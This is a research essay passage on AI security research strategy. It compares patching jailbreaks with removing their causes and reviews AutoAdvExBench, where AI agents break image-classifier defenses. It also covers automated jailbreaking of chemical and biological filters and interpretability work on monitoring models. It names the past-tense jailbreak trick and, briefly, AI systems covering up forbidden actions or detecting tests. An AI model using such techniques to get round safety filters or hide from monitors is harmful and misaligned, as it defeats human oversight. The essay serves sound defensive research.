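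Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to their proposal, that simplified problems may drift away from real threats. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading models at the time, which automated attacks had missed. Schwinn and colleagues also concede that models may change so quickly that results on simple problems become obsolete. They therefore present their proposal as a complement to work on the full problem, not a replacement.

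### An invented calculation

An invented example helps to compare patching exploits with removing their causes. Suppose a model has 1,000 exploits, and an attacker is equally likely to hit on any of them with each try. One developer patches 50 exploits individually. The other 950 still work, so each try succeeds 95% of the time. Another developer instead removes two causes that lie behind 800 of the exploits, which reduces the success rate to 20%.

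Removing causes is far better by this measure, but it hardly helps against someone who can keep trying. The chance that at least one of ten independent tries succeeds is

1 − 0.8^10 = 0.89, or 89%.

To get this below 10%, the developer would have to remove 990 of the 1,000 exploits. Limiting the number of tries helps long before that point. If the developer suspends an account after its first failed attack, an attacker with one account succeeds 20% of the time once the two causes are gone, compared with 95% after the 50 patches. The kind of monitoring that Eykholt and colleagues recommend is therefore more useful once a developer has removed some common causes.

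The example favors removing causes partly because it treats all exploits as equally easy to find, which real exploits are not. Suppose nine attackers in ten copy a prompt from a public list, and the 50 patches cover that whole list. Only the tenth attacker can then succeed, so a first try works 9.5% of the time on average. Patching well-known exploits can therefore be the better choice against people who don't search for their own.

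The example also assumes that removing a cause removes every exploit it produces. If the repair misses 80 of the 800, 280 exploits remain in total, and an attacker with ten tries succeeds 96% of the time. KataGo's trouble with rings and the failure of circuit breakers suggest such gaps are common.

### What single exploits are good for

The calculation assumes the causes are known, but people usually discover a cause by comparing exploits, so someone has to collect exploits first. Anthropic's researchers identified the weakness in their separate filters only after testers found a series of flaws, and nobody knew that KataGo would give away stones until an adversary exploited it.

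Exploits also provide training examples and test cases for defenses, and they can prove that a danger is real. Schwinn and colleagues mention attacks on a commercial system for matching images and on tools meant to protect artists' work from AI imitation. In such cases, people may already rely on the protection, so a single break is worth publishing even if nobody can explain it in general terms.

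These reasons apply mostly to new kinds of exploits. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe that academics usually don't consider breaking one more defense a research contribution. Published attack papers tend to identify a failure that many defenses share.

### Letting AI agents break defenses

*AutoAdvExBench* tests whether language models can do the routine part of this work. It contains 75 defenses for image classifiers, 51 from real research code and 24 rewritten as exercises for students. An AI agent receives the code and 1,000 images to alter within the usual limits. An attack succeeds if it reduces the classifier's accuracy to less than half of its normal level. The agent first gets the defense to run, then makes it possible to compute gradients, tries a single gradient step, and finally extends this to many steps.

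| Model | Exercises broken, of 24 | Real defenses broken, of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

(The paper also gives the 6 as 9 in one place.)

Many of the failures had little to do with robustness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to get 20 of the 51 real defenses running in a usable form. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions it didn't have. Other failures involved expert skill. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix.

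Claude 3.5 Sonnet's attempts were cheap, at $0.51 per defense, so its six successes on real code cost about $4 each, including the failed attempts. The models tested date from early 2025 or earlier, and agents have since become much better at programming, so the low success rates are a poor guide to what current models can do.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* provides more recent evidence. In February 2026, the company set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all participants in its bounty program combined. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounty programs that had tested its biology filters between April and September. Anthropic both set and judged this goal, but the result is plausible because Franco's tests of the company's models also used attacks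 that a language model wrote without expert help.

Automated attacks would let designers run an agent against a new defense on the first day, before spending months on it. But attackers can use agents too, and agents can make many more attempts. In the invented example, the attacker's chance of success after the two causes are gone rises from 89% with ten tries to more than 99.99% with fifty. Automation therefore shifts the value of research from finding one more exploit toward working out what many exploits have in common.

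### What understanding costs

Interpretability researchers have found that this second task takes a lot of work when they try to explain whole networks. Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted away from its long-term goal of breaking networks into understandable parts and describing how all the parts work together. A complete account had proved difficult. The team now focuses on work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

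Another reason, besides cost, was that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Anthropic therefore expects to catch less by reading what they write, and it wants better ways to monitor their internal activity soon. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Nanda (2025) gives an example in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. In Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model could tell that it was in a test, directly adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than more complex methods.

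Both teams gave up on explaining everything but kept trying to explain particular failures. Lindsey says his team increasingly investigates the causes of specific incidents, including AI systems attacking real computer systems or trying to cover up forbidden actions. The research on refusal directions and on KataGo's rings also tried to explain particular behaviors rather than whole networks. The change at Anthropic is therefore evidence against waiting for a full theory of neural networks before working on security, but not against looking for the cause of a known failure.

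Not everyone accepts that full explanations are so hard to produce. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image classifier, seemed to have a clear meaning. After ordinary improvements to the network's design that kept its size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis. If it holds for large language models, explanations will become much easier to produce, but repairs may remain difficult, as with KataGo's rings.

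### Tests for a milestone

These arguments suggest four tests for a proposed milestone: people can check whether someone has reached it, a failed attempt teaches them something, the milestone isolates one difficulty, and the result also applies to the problem they care about.

Rando's and Schwinn's groups insist most on results that can be checked. *AutoAdvExBench* meets this requirement easily, because a program can measure a classifier's accuracy. Results are harder to check when a milestone depends on a language model's verdict.

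Researchers learn little from a failed attempt if it has many possible explanations. The hidden trigger would rule out one explanation, that no successful prompt exists. The four steps in *AutoAdvExBench* also help, by showing where each agent got stuck.

Those steps also combine different difficulties. An agent might be unable to run a ten-year-old library or unable to repair a gradient, and either counts as failing to break the defense. Measuring only the ability to repair gradients would require supplying working code, which is roughly what the student exercises do.

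Scores on the exercises, however, don't predict performance on real defenses well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on the exercises but worse on real defenses, so choosing between them by exercise score would have meant picking the wrong model. Nanda recommends simple, objective tasks that connect to a concrete safety goal, but a plausible connection is not enough. The exercises use published defenses with the code tidied up, and even that small change reversed the ranking.

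Isolating a difficulty will often make the results less applicable to real problems, because every complication that a researcher removes is one that real attackers and defenders still face. Researchers can find out early how much this matters by testing a few real cases alongside the simplified ones. Carlini and colleagues ran the same agents on both real and simplified defenses, and discovered the gap in results before anyone had spent years improving scores on the simplified ones.
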